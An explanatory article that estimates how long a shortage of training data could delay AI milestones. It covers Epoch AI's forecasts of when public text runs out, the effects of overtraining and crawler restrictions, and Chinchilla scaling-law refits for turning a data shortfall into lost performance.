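# Data bottlenecks and AI timelines: estimating how long a shortage of training data could delay AI progress

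## What a data bottleneck is

A data bottleneck is a shortage of training data that delays an AI capability. Current AI systems learn from examples, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists data as one of the three inputs that drive progress, along with computing power ("compute") and better algorithms. All three have grown quickly, with training datasets expanding about 2.5-fold a year and the compute used for the largest models about fivefold. The experts think such growth is technically feasible until around 2030, but they say evidence about the supply of training data after that is limited.

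Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach some level of skill therefore has to decide how much time, if any, to add for a shortage of data. Opinions differ widely. Transformer's news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* finds that the two camps disagree far more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will. One side expects the transformation to begin within months of AI automating its own research, while the other allows five years, 20, or longer.

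### The kinds of data that training needs

Language models process text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A 300-word letter is roughly 400 tokens. Researchers count tokens to compare the amount of text in the world with the amount used in a training run. The comparison is approximate because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

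Most of that consumption happens in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Given the words "leave the cake in the oven for forty", for example, the model should learn to predict "minutes". Pre-training requires billions or trillions of examples on every sort of subject, and it takes weeks or months.

Post-training comes next and uses demonstrations, ratings or checked tasks to shape what the model can do and how it behaves. For example, a person reads two draft replies to a customer whose parcel has gone missing and marks the better one, and training then makes replies like that one more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive, although synthetic data (training data that an AI system produces) has begun to reduce the labour. So pre-training can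 run out of available text, while post-training is more likely to run short of working hours from people who know the subject.

Much of post-training now takes place in reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success, as judged by an automatic or rubric-based check. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of an imitation spreadsheet program. The model has to turn raw sales data into a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the table with a reference solution. Such a task is more like a school exercise with an answer key than a text, and somebody has to write both the exercise and the key. Barber and Denain call making these tasks a key bottleneck, because without varied and well-made tasks a developer risks wasting much of the compute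 it uses for practice.

A workflow record is the full sequence of inputs, attempts, feedback and revisions behind a finished piece of work. For a quarterly sales report, the record would include the manager's request, the figures the analyst pulled and threw out, a colleague's remark that the second chart is misleading, and every earlier version of the slides. Offices tend to keep the final slides and lose much of the rest.

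AI companies have begun to collect such material, but so far only parts of it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a Wired report that OpenAI and the data firm Handshake AI asked contractors for files from past or current jobs, along with the original request. These show the task and the finished work, but not the steps between them. In April 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune, citing Reuters, that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Such a log shows the steps a person took, though presumably little of the reasoning behind them.

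### Quantity, quality and coverage

A count of tokens or tasks does not show what kind of data is missing. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, divides data into finer categories, which he credits to Herbie Bradley.

A developer with a shortage of quantity needs more of the kinds of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles or coding exercises at the same difficulty. With a shortage of quality, the examples show the right skills at too low a standard. The developer may need expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, harder coding exercises, or just a filter that removes the worst material. With a shortage of coverage, the data lacks certain knowledge and skills, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

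The same file can add quantity for one developer and coverage for another, depending on what data each already has. In one of Davidson's examples, a collection is full of finished financial models in Excel but has no record of anybody building one. A million more finished models would add quantity but very little coverage, because the skill of building them shows only in the steps. Workflow records, which capture those steps, therefore mainly add coverage, at least until a developer has a fair number of them. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. For example, a stricter filter raises the average quality of a collection but makes it smaller. An estimate in tokens measures quantity, so it will understate the problem wherever the gap is in coverage.

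### Three phases in which a shortage could bind

Davidson also distinguishes three phases in which a shortage might strike. In the first, which he calls scaling, developers continue much as they have until AI systems match people at AI research. His preferred test for this is whether a company would make about as much research progress with its AIs and no human researchers as with its human researchers and no AI developed after 2020. The next phase might be a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without much more hardware. Broad deployment comes after that, when AI systems learn thousands of jobs across the economy from data about those jobs.

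Each phase would have its own data gaps. Code is abundant today, but there is much less data that demonstrates good judgement about which experiments to run, and this shortage might delay human-level AI research. During an explosion, human examples would stop being useful because they can't demonstrate better-than-human performance or techniques that AI systems have only just invented. For deployment, people use the relevant skills at work every day, but their firms may not want to share the records.

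Davidson expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. His critics expect more trouble, though they point to different shortages. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, told the publication Transformer that AI research itself consists of many skills that each take real-world experience to learn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

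The length of the delay also depends on which stage of AI progress the data shortage slows. If AI takes longer to match people at research, everything that depends on automated research will, other things equal, be delayed too. A shortage that slows only deployment doesn't delay the research milestones.

### When a shortage causes a delay

Scarcity by itself delays nothing. Data is a binding constraint on a milestone only if everything else that the milestone requires would have been ready sooner. Suppose, to keep things simple, that developers assemble all the inputs in parallel and that no input can replace another. Let *T*<sub>data</sub> be the date by which enough suitable data exists, and *T*<sub>other</sub> the date by which the compute, the algorithms and the rest are in place. The milestone arrives on the later of the two dates, and so

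delay = max(0, *T*<sub>data</sub> − *T*<sub>other</sub>).

If the data is ready in 2031 and everything else needed is ready in 2029, the data shortage delays progress by two years. If a chip shortage pushes everything else back to 2032, the data shortage causes no delay, even though collecting the data takes just as long.

Both assumptions are too strict. Inputs can partly replace one another, since a better algorithm may need fewer examples, which brings *T*<sub>data</sub> forward. Some work also cannot begin until the data has been used. In medicine, for example, AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a lack of patient data delays such a system by a year, its approval also moves back by about a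 year. A data shortage can add no delay while other work is still going on alongside data collection, but it pushes back any work that has to wait for the result.

The delay caused by a data shortage is the date of a milestone with the shortage minus its date without it, all else equal. Nobody can observe this difference, because only one of the two cases ever happens. Davidson gives 2025 as an example. Good internet text was limited, and he holds that progress was slower than it would have been with more of it, but the overall pace kept up because new techniques such as reinforcement learning arrived. A forecaster who looked only at the trend would have seen no harm from the shortage. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and blame data for a slowdown that came from cautious investors or scarce electricity. Davidson's claim about 2025 also depends on a case that didn't happen, and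 he doesn't estimate how much progress was lost.

### What an estimator has to fix first

The delay is the difference between the dates when an event would happen with and without the data shortage. An estimator has to define the event, estimate when it would happen, and describe the world without the shortage.

The event needs a definition strict enough that two people would agree on whether it had occurred. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the superhuman coder, the milestone behind the scenario AI 2027. A company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its compute budget could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not include deciding which experiments are worth running. By December 2025 the same group of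 forecasters had changed the milestone to an "Automated Coder", meaning the full automation of coding. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier model did. Much of that shift came from more modest assumptions about how far AI speeds up research beforehand, so attributing the difference between the two dates to data would be a serious mistake.

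The date is the baseline forecast, before any separate allowance for a data shortage. It should come with a range and a definition of arrival. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, give medians with 80% intervals and count the superhuman coder as having arrived when the leading company has it internally, which may be earlier than any public release.

The counterfactual is the easiest of these to leave vague. "Without the shortage" could mean unlimited data of every kind or a supply that keeps growing at its past rate, and the first reading gives a delay at least as long as the second. The choice also has to fit the baseline. Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large-scale catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no significant disruption of supply chains. They don't rule out a data shortage, so their dates may already make some allowance for one. In that case, adding the whole delay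 to their dates would count part of it twice.

### One shortage, two delays

The choice of milestone alone can determine the estimated delay from a data shortage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended.

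METR, the evaluation organisation that developed the measure, draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Results in other areas can be very different. A note by one of the researchers (METR, 2026) puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. A long horizon in coding is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can do office work in general, much of which also involves other people and has no automatic test of success.

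Compare the superhuman coder with a second milestone, the automation of most office work. The second needs a definition as well. It might mean that AI systems could do most of the tasks that people now do at a desk, or that they in fact do them, and years may separate the two; even coding assistants took between one and four years to become widespread among developers, by the account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Let it mean the ability. Suppose further that both milestones require workflow records and that developers start today with none. The records for coding come from the AI companies' own staff, at work that those companies can watch as closely as they like. The records for office work lie scattered over many occupations and thousands of employers. With purely illustrative figures, counted in years from today, the formula gives:

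| Milestone | Enough records | Everything else ready | Milestone arrives | Delay from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Most office work automated | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The same lack of records delays one milestone by two years and the other not at all. The rows are not independent, because a superhuman coder that arrived on time might help find algorithms that learn from far fewer records, which would make the seven in the second row too high. Much of the disagreement between Davidson and his critics is about how much too high it would be.

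Single figures like these also don't show how uncertain each one is. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for every uncertain input, computes the delay, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible delays instead of one number. It can show, for example, that a shortage with a typical delay of zero still has a positive average delay, because late data holds up progress but early data doesn't speed it up.

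The estimate follows a fixed order, starting with how much data exists, how much the milestone needs, and how fast people can collect the difference. The estimator then accounts for substitutes, chiefly synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and next for transfer, which is how far learning from one domain or task length improves performance on another and so reduces the need for data. A simulation combines these quantities into a distribution of delays. The estimator then applies that distribution to the baseline forecast to get a date, and checks the model against any relevant evidence.

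## Estimating when public text runs out

Public text is the easiest kind of training data to count, because search engines and web archives already index much of it. The best-known estimate comes from a team at Epoch AI. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that AI developers would use up high-quality language data before 2026. After the team revised its method, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the most likely date at about 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They count text as having run out when a single training run uses as much text as the whole usable stock, though developers can keep using the text after that.

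The forecast needs estimates of how much usable text people have written and put online, and how fast training datasets will grow towards that amount.

### Counting the text on the web

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues infer the number of pages from Google's search results. They measure how often a word appears in a large sample of web pages and then look up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. A single word gives a noisy estimate, so they repeat this with 100 words, from very common to rare. The median estimate is 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive that supplies text for most language models, held 75 billion unique addresses at the time.

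The raw stock of text is the number of pages times the average amount of text per page. The upper estimate for the indexed web is about 1,000 trillion tokens.

Much text is outside the index, on closed platforms and in private messages. For Facebook, Villalobos and colleagues assume that three billion users each write one post and five comments a month, or very roughly 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Facebook has 3.6% of web traffic, so if text is proportional to traffic, all such platforms together hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation from Reddit gives only 140 trillion. The researchers average four such estimates to get 760 trillion, and warn that the figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten. Messaging apps might add another 1,000 trillion.

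Villalobos and colleagues think that using all of this private text would postpone exhaustion by only about a year and a half. They also doubt that developers will get it. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy, social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages, and rival companies each hold only part of the text.

The supply of public text grows slowly. Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for a decade, perhaps because old pages vanish about as fast as new ones appear. In December 2024, a Nature feature reported the team's estimate that usable text grows by less than 10% a year, while training datasets more than double.

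### Which text is good enough

Raw web text includes duplicates, spam and machine-generated filler, so the estimate needs a rule for what to keep. The 2022 version and the revision differ most in that rule.

In 2022, the team examined three well-known training collections then in use. Each drew about half of its text from the web and the rest from books, scientific papers, code and news. The team estimated how many words were available in books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion), papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion). It then assumed that these sources would make up 30% to 50% of any high-quality collection, which gave a total of about 9 trillion words, or roughly 10 trillion tokens. Under that assumption, a collection can't grow much once the books and papers are used up, however much web text is left.

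Later experiments undermined this assumption by showing that carefully filtered web text, which is far more abundant, can train a model better than curated sources do. According to Villalobos and colleagues, this finding alone increased the estimated high-quality stock fivefold. Other researchers found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance (see the next section). Villalobos and colleagues count this repetition as extra text, which multiplies their estimate by another two to five.

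Multiplying 10 trillion tokens by five, and then by two to five, gives 100 to 250 trillion. The revision's central estimate is slightly higher, at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues call this the "effective" stock, meaning the number of tokens a model could usefully train on, counting repeats. The amount of distinct text is therefore several times smaller.

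### Projecting demand

The revision projects the growth of training datasets in two ways and mixes the results. One extends the historical trend. The other is based on how much text a developer would want for a given amount of compute.

Training a model takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens it reads. For a fixed amount of compute *C*, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. A common rule is that performance is best at around 20 tokens per parameter, a balance that researchers call compute-optimal. Putting *N* = *D*/20 into *C* = 6*ND* gives

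*C* = 0.3 *D*², and so *D* = √(*C* / 0.3).

The need for text therefore grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold in a year, datasets grow about 2.2-fold. By this rule, a stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. Villalobos and colleagues estimate 5 × 10<sup>28</sup>, and they expected developers to reach that level in 2028.

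A more recent compute figure fits that date. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At fivefold growth a year, compute would take 2.9 years to grow another 100-fold, to 5 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the trend would reach that level in the middle of 2028. But this date is for total training compute, which now includes a share for reinforcement learning that uses no new web text. If that share keeps growing, demand for text will reach the limit later than this estimate.

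### The exhaustion formula

A simple formula captures most of the forecast. Suppose the largest dataset today has *D* tokens and grows by a factor *g* each year, while the stock stays at *S*. After *t* years the dataset has *D* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> tokens. Setting this equal to *S* and solving for *t* gives

years left = ln(*S* / *D*) / ln(*g*).

For example, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would have to grow 20-fold to use up a stock of 300 trillion. If it grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the text lasts 3.3 years (ln 20 / ln 2.5 = 3.00 / 0.92). The text lasts 2.1 years under the low estimate of the stock, 100 trillion tokens, and 4.6 years under the high estimate, 1,000 trillion.

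The stock estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the dates differ by only 2.5 years because data use grows exponentially. Villalobos similarly told Nature that a tenfold increase in the stock would delay exhaustion by around three years, which corresponds to data use growing about 2.15 times a year, slightly slower than the 2.5-year gap implies.

An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally, rather than shifting the date by a fixed number of years as an error in the stock does. Published estimates of growth vary a good deal. In the 2022 version, language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's page on dataset trends gives 3.7-fold. The table applies each rate to the same 15 trillion tokens.

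| Growth per year | Years left, stock of 100 trillion | Years left, stock of 300 trillion | Years left, stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 2.5 times | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 3.7 times | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

For the central estimate of the stock, the choice between published growth rates moves the date by 3.3 years. That is more than the tenfold uncertainty about the stock moves it at 2.5-fold growth, so estimators should probably spend most of their time on the growth rate.

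The formula treats the stock as fixed. If the stock grows by a factor *s* a year, *g* / *s* replaces *g*. Growth of 10% a year, the top of the range cited in Nature, lengthens the central case from 3.3 to 3.6 years, so assuming a fixed stock changes the estimate only slightly.

### How overtraining moves the date

The compute-optimal rule gives the best model for a given training budget, but developers also have to pay to run the model afterwards, and smaller models cost less to run. Many developers therefore "overtrain", or train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the recommended ratio.

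The same equations give the effect on the date. A developer that uses *k* times the recommended ratio at the same training compute needs √*k* times as much text. Fivefold overtraining therefore requires 2.2 times as much text, which equals one year's growth in demand when compute grows fivefold a year. Hundredfold overtraining requires ten times as much, or about 2.9 years' growth. Villalobos and colleagues estimate matching dates, with the stock fully used by 2027 under fivefold overtraining and by 2025 under hundredfold. Applying Llama 3's ratio to the largest runs would make the date about a year and a half earlier than 2028.

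The most profitable amount of overtraining depends on how customers respond to price and quality. In the appendix to the revision, Villalobos and colleagues model a developer that divides a fixed compute budget between training and serving. Generating each token for a customer takes 2*N* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters, so halving *N* halves the compute per token. Demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price. When demand responds only weakly to price, the most profitable model is close to compute-optimal. When it responds strongly to both price and quality, the most profitable model can be overtrained a hundredfold. The team chose these demand curves for plausibility and did not fit them to sales figures, so the 2025 date was always the extreme case. The dataset sizes that developers have disclosed since then do not support that date.

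### Why the forecast moved by four years

The 2022 version's projection from the historical trend gave a median date of mid-2024 for running out of high-quality text, with a 90% interval that ended in late 2025. Less than two years later, the same team's median was 2028, well outside the earlier interval.

Almost all of the change in the projected date came from a larger estimate of the stock. The estimate rose 30-fold, from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, which adds 3.7 years under the formula at 2.5-fold annual growth. It rose because researchers had learned that text the team had classed as low quality was good enough after filtering, and that models could be trained on it more than once, not because the web had grown 30-fold. The 2022 version had a separate forecast for low-quality text, with a median of 2032 on the historical trend, and the revised date falls between the two earlier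 forecasts.

The old interval was too narrow because it covered uncertainty about how much text of a certain kind existed, but assumed that developers would need that kind. The revised interval is wider, but it can't account for another discovery that changes which text counts. Such a discovery could also bring the date forward, for example if the filtered web turned out to contain much less of what advanced models need. Still, the forecast held up fairly well, since the date moved by only four years even though the team later estimated that it had the stock wrong by a factor of 30. A forecaster who uses the revised date should allow for another shift of that size.

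### Dataset sizes since the revision

The trend held up to the spring of 2025. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. In April 2025, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many, and Meta's Llama 4 models used about 30 trillion. Whether the formula starts from Llama 3 or Qwen3, it predicts that 300 trillion tokens will be exhausted in the second half of 2027.

Since then, much less information about training datasets has become public. Epoch AI's table runs to August 2025, and most of its later entries are smaller than Qwen3's, such as 16 trillion tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 23 trillion for Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, listed at 150 trillion. That figure is weak evidence because the table gives no basis for it and lists only 23 trillion for the smaller model OpenAI released the same day.

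The totals that developers disclosed in 2026 are smaller still. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, gives a total of about 12.5 trillion tokens. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.1 trillion, all from open datasets. Neither figure comes from one of the companies with the largest training runs. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes that Alibaba announced no total for Qwen3.8, the successor to Qwen3, and that MiniMax announced none for M3.1-Flash.

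At 2.5-fold growth, the largest dataset should have reached about 90 trillion tokens by April 2026, but no developer has clearly disclosed one that size. The leading companies may have such datasets and not disclose them. Growth may also have slowed, either because good text is already scarce or because developers now get more from reinforcement learning. These explanations have opposite implications for a delay model, and we can't tell from the published totals which is right. Forecasters should therefore use a wide range of growth rates after 2025 instead of extending the old trend.

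The choice of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects these totals. The Motif team's 12.5 trillion tokens would exceed 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compared. At 2.5-fold annual growth, an error of that size would shift the date by only about two and a half months.

### Websites that close their doors

The estimates above count text that developers could reach in principle, but many website owners now deny access to some crawlers (programs that download web pages). Shayne Longpre, who leads a volunteer project that audits AI datasets, examined the best and most-used web sources in three large collections. Nature reports that the share of tokens in these sources that sites had closed to specific crawlers rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

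Even losing a third of the stock would bring exhaustion forward by only about five months at 2.5-fold annual growth. But this understates the damage, because the restrictions are concentrated among the best sources. A developer that loses newspapers but keeps discussion forums has worse data as well as less of it. The restrictions also hurt newcomers more than established companies, which may already have copies of the older pages.

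Copyright claims may make the text more expensive. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight other newspapers followed in April 2024. OpenAI has called the Times's case meritless, and AI developers argue that a model may learn from public text as a person may. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors over books it had taken from pirate libraries. Some companies had already begun to buy access. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure high-quality text and sometimes paying for it. Buying licences can relieve part of the shortage, but rich companies can afford them more easily than universities can, and Longpre expects academics to suffer most.

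### Newer counts, images and video

No later study seems to have replaced the estimate of 300 trillion tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl, which covers part of the web, at more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens, with three to five billion pages added each month. The page count is four times the number of addresses in the 2024 revision, presumably because it includes repeated visits to the same page. The token figure is a rough minimum for unfiltered text and is not a reason to change the estimate of the effective stock.

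Images and video could enlarge the supply. Villalobos and colleagues convert them into text by assuming that an image, or a second of video, carries as much useful information as about 30 tokens. People take a couple of trillion pictures a year, so ten years' worth comes to a few hundred trillion tokens. For video, the team starts with YouTube, where users upload 500 hours every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. It estimates 100 trillion tokens over ten years, then divides by YouTube's 7% share of web traffic to get roughly a quadrillion. But the stated inputs multiply to 300 trillion for YouTube alone, which would make the video total about four quadrillion. Even that larger total, about 14 times the effective stock of text, would add only about three years under the formula.

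This estimate depends on counting each image as 30 tokens, a compromise between two very different figures. One study found that an image holds at least as much information as three tokens of text, while the programs that feed images to models often use hundreds of tokens per image. The conversion also assumes that what a model learns from images helps it with language. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic about visual data. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model is trained on. But his comparison counts raw data, and successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so it shows little about how much a language model could gain. Video does have a clear advantage over text, because cameras can quickly produce more of it. The image sensors made in 2020 could record about a thousand times as much video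 in a year as is now on the web.

### Why progress doesn't stop on that date

A developer that has used all the available text can still build larger models. Villalobos and colleagues call this "undertraining" because the model has less text per parameter than the compute-optimal rule recommends. In their simplified model, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, undertraining can bring gains equal to those from up to another hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited text. To get those gains, the developer has to use 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They estimate that progress could continue this way for three to six years, slowing until it levels off. Starting from 2028, it would level off between 2031 and 2034 if nothing else improved.

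Villalobos and colleagues conclude that training mainly on public human text can't continue for another decade, but that developers will probably have alternatives before it ends. Algorithms need less compute every year to reach the same performance, probably in part because they learn more from each token, although nobody knows how much this contributes. Developers can also use synthetic data and have models learn by acting and observing the results. When the paper was revised, the leading companies spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues argue that a real shortage would reverse this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind similarly suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that developers may overcome a shortage of high-quality data "relatively smoothly" by training on data that AI systems generate through interaction. They mention this in passing and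 don't estimate how long the change would take.

A shortage can also begin before the exhaustion date. Developers use the best text first, so the remaining text gets worse as they approach the limit. Text on a particular subject can run out while plenty of other text remains. Longpre told Nature in late 2024 that he strongly suspected the shortage was already having an effect.

For these reasons, the exhaustion date can't be used as *T*<sub>data</sub>, the date by which enough suitable data exists for a milestone. If the superhuman coder needs no more than 100 trillion tokens of public text, running out at 300 trillion doesn't delay it. If it needs the equivalent of 1,000 trillion, the delay depends on how quickly developers can make up the missing 700 trillion by other means, and on how much worse a model performs without that data.

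## Converting a data shortage into lost performance

A developer that wants 1,000 trillion tokens and can find only 300 trillion will train a worse model, and to estimate the delay, we need to know how much worse. The usual measure is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the text is "leave the cake in the oven for forty minutes" and the model gives "minutes" a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 0.69. At 90%, the loss would be 0.11. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text that the model hasn't seen.

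### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>.

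*L* is the predicted loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The fitted values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

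The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test the law. For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 406.4 / (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.34</sup>, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup>, or 0.163. Adding *E* gives a loss of 1.94. Training the same model on 300 trillion tokens, 214 times as much text, would reduce the data term to 0.036 and the loss to 1.81, which is about 7% lower.

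The table also includes OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and two hypothetical models of the same size trained on far more text.

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 70 billion | 300 trillion | 0.083 | 0.036 | 1.81 |
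| 175 billion | 300 trillion | 0.061 | 0.036 | 1.79 |
| 175 billion | 1,000 trillion | 0.061 | 0.026 | 1.78 |

Between GPT-3 and the last row, the data term falls almost tenfold, but the loss falls by only 11% because *E* does not change. Even unlimited text and a model of unlimited size would lower GPT-3's loss by no more than 16%. The tenfold figure is based on a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens of public text, the top of the interval that Villalobos and colleagues give. With their central estimate of 300 trillion, the data term falls sevenfold.

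One could object that no model can reduce its loss below *E*, so only the loss above *E* should count. By that measure, training on 1,000 trillion tokens would cut GPT-3's avoidable loss from 0.31 to 0.09, a factor of 3.6. This is a large improvement but well short of tenfold.

### How later fits change the data term

The numbers above use Hoffmann and colleagues' published values, which turned out to be poor. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of each point in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to these points and got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

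They found two causes for the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged their fitting errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, and the original team confirmed this. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because the formula raises a number in the trillions to the power β, this small change increases Chinchilla's data term from 0.142 to 0.163.

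Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) report a third set of values in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They fitted the formula to their own models, which were trained on C4, a filtered collection of web text. The table compares the data terms.

| Fit | β | 1.4 trillion tokens | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.163 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
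| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.353 | 0.077 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

The two later fits agree closely, although they come from different models and text. In both, the data term is less than half the original value for Chinchilla and about a third of it for 300 trillion tokens. With the original values, limited data raises Chinchilla's loss twice as much as limited size does, so data looks like the main obstacle to progress. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the two terms are about equal (0.075 for data and 0.082 for size).

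For the developer with 300 trillion tokens that wanted 1,000 trillion, the penalty is the difference between the last two columns, which is 0.010 with the original values and 0.004 with the refit. These differences are hard to interpret on their own, but the law can be used to convert them to compute. Suppose the developer had planned a model of 50 trillion parameters, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In the refit, a model 5.7 times as large would reach the planned loss on 300 trillion tokens, with 1.7 times the planned compute. With the original values, no model of any size could reach it, because the data term at 300 trillion tokens is larger than both terms of the planned model combined. The choice between two fits to the same experiments therefore determines whether the developer needs moderately more compute or cannot reach the planned loss at all. An estimator should use the later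 values.

The later exponents also support the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, on which the projected demand for text depends. A derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows only if α and β are about equal. The refit exponents meet this condition. The original values imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which differs from the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

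All of these calculations extrapolate the law far beyond the experiments it was fitted to. A dataset of 300 trillion tokens is 600 times the largest in the original experiments, and the refit's standard error for *B* is more than half the estimate itself. The formula may also have the wrong form, since it adds the loss from limited model size to the loss from limited data as if neither affected the other. *Skaling* (2026) lets them interact, which more than halves the error in extrapolating to larger datasets on one large set of training runs. The Monte Carlo simulation should therefore use a wide range for the penalty, even for a known stock of text.

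### Training on the same text again

In the law, every token counts as new, but a developer that runs short of data can train the model on the same text several times. Each full pass through the text is called an epoch. The performance lost to a shortage therefore depends partly on how much a repeated token improves the model compared with a new one.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. In one comparison, a model of 8.7 billion parameters read 178 billion different tokens once, while a model of the same size read 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. On 19 language tasks, the team likewise found no significant difference between fresh text and up to about four epochs. They summarised the results by replacing *D* in the law with an effective amount of data,

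*D′* = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e<sup>−*R* / *R*\*</sup>),

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* the number of epochs after the first, and *R*\* a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the distinct text, and sixteen are worth 10.5 times. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times.

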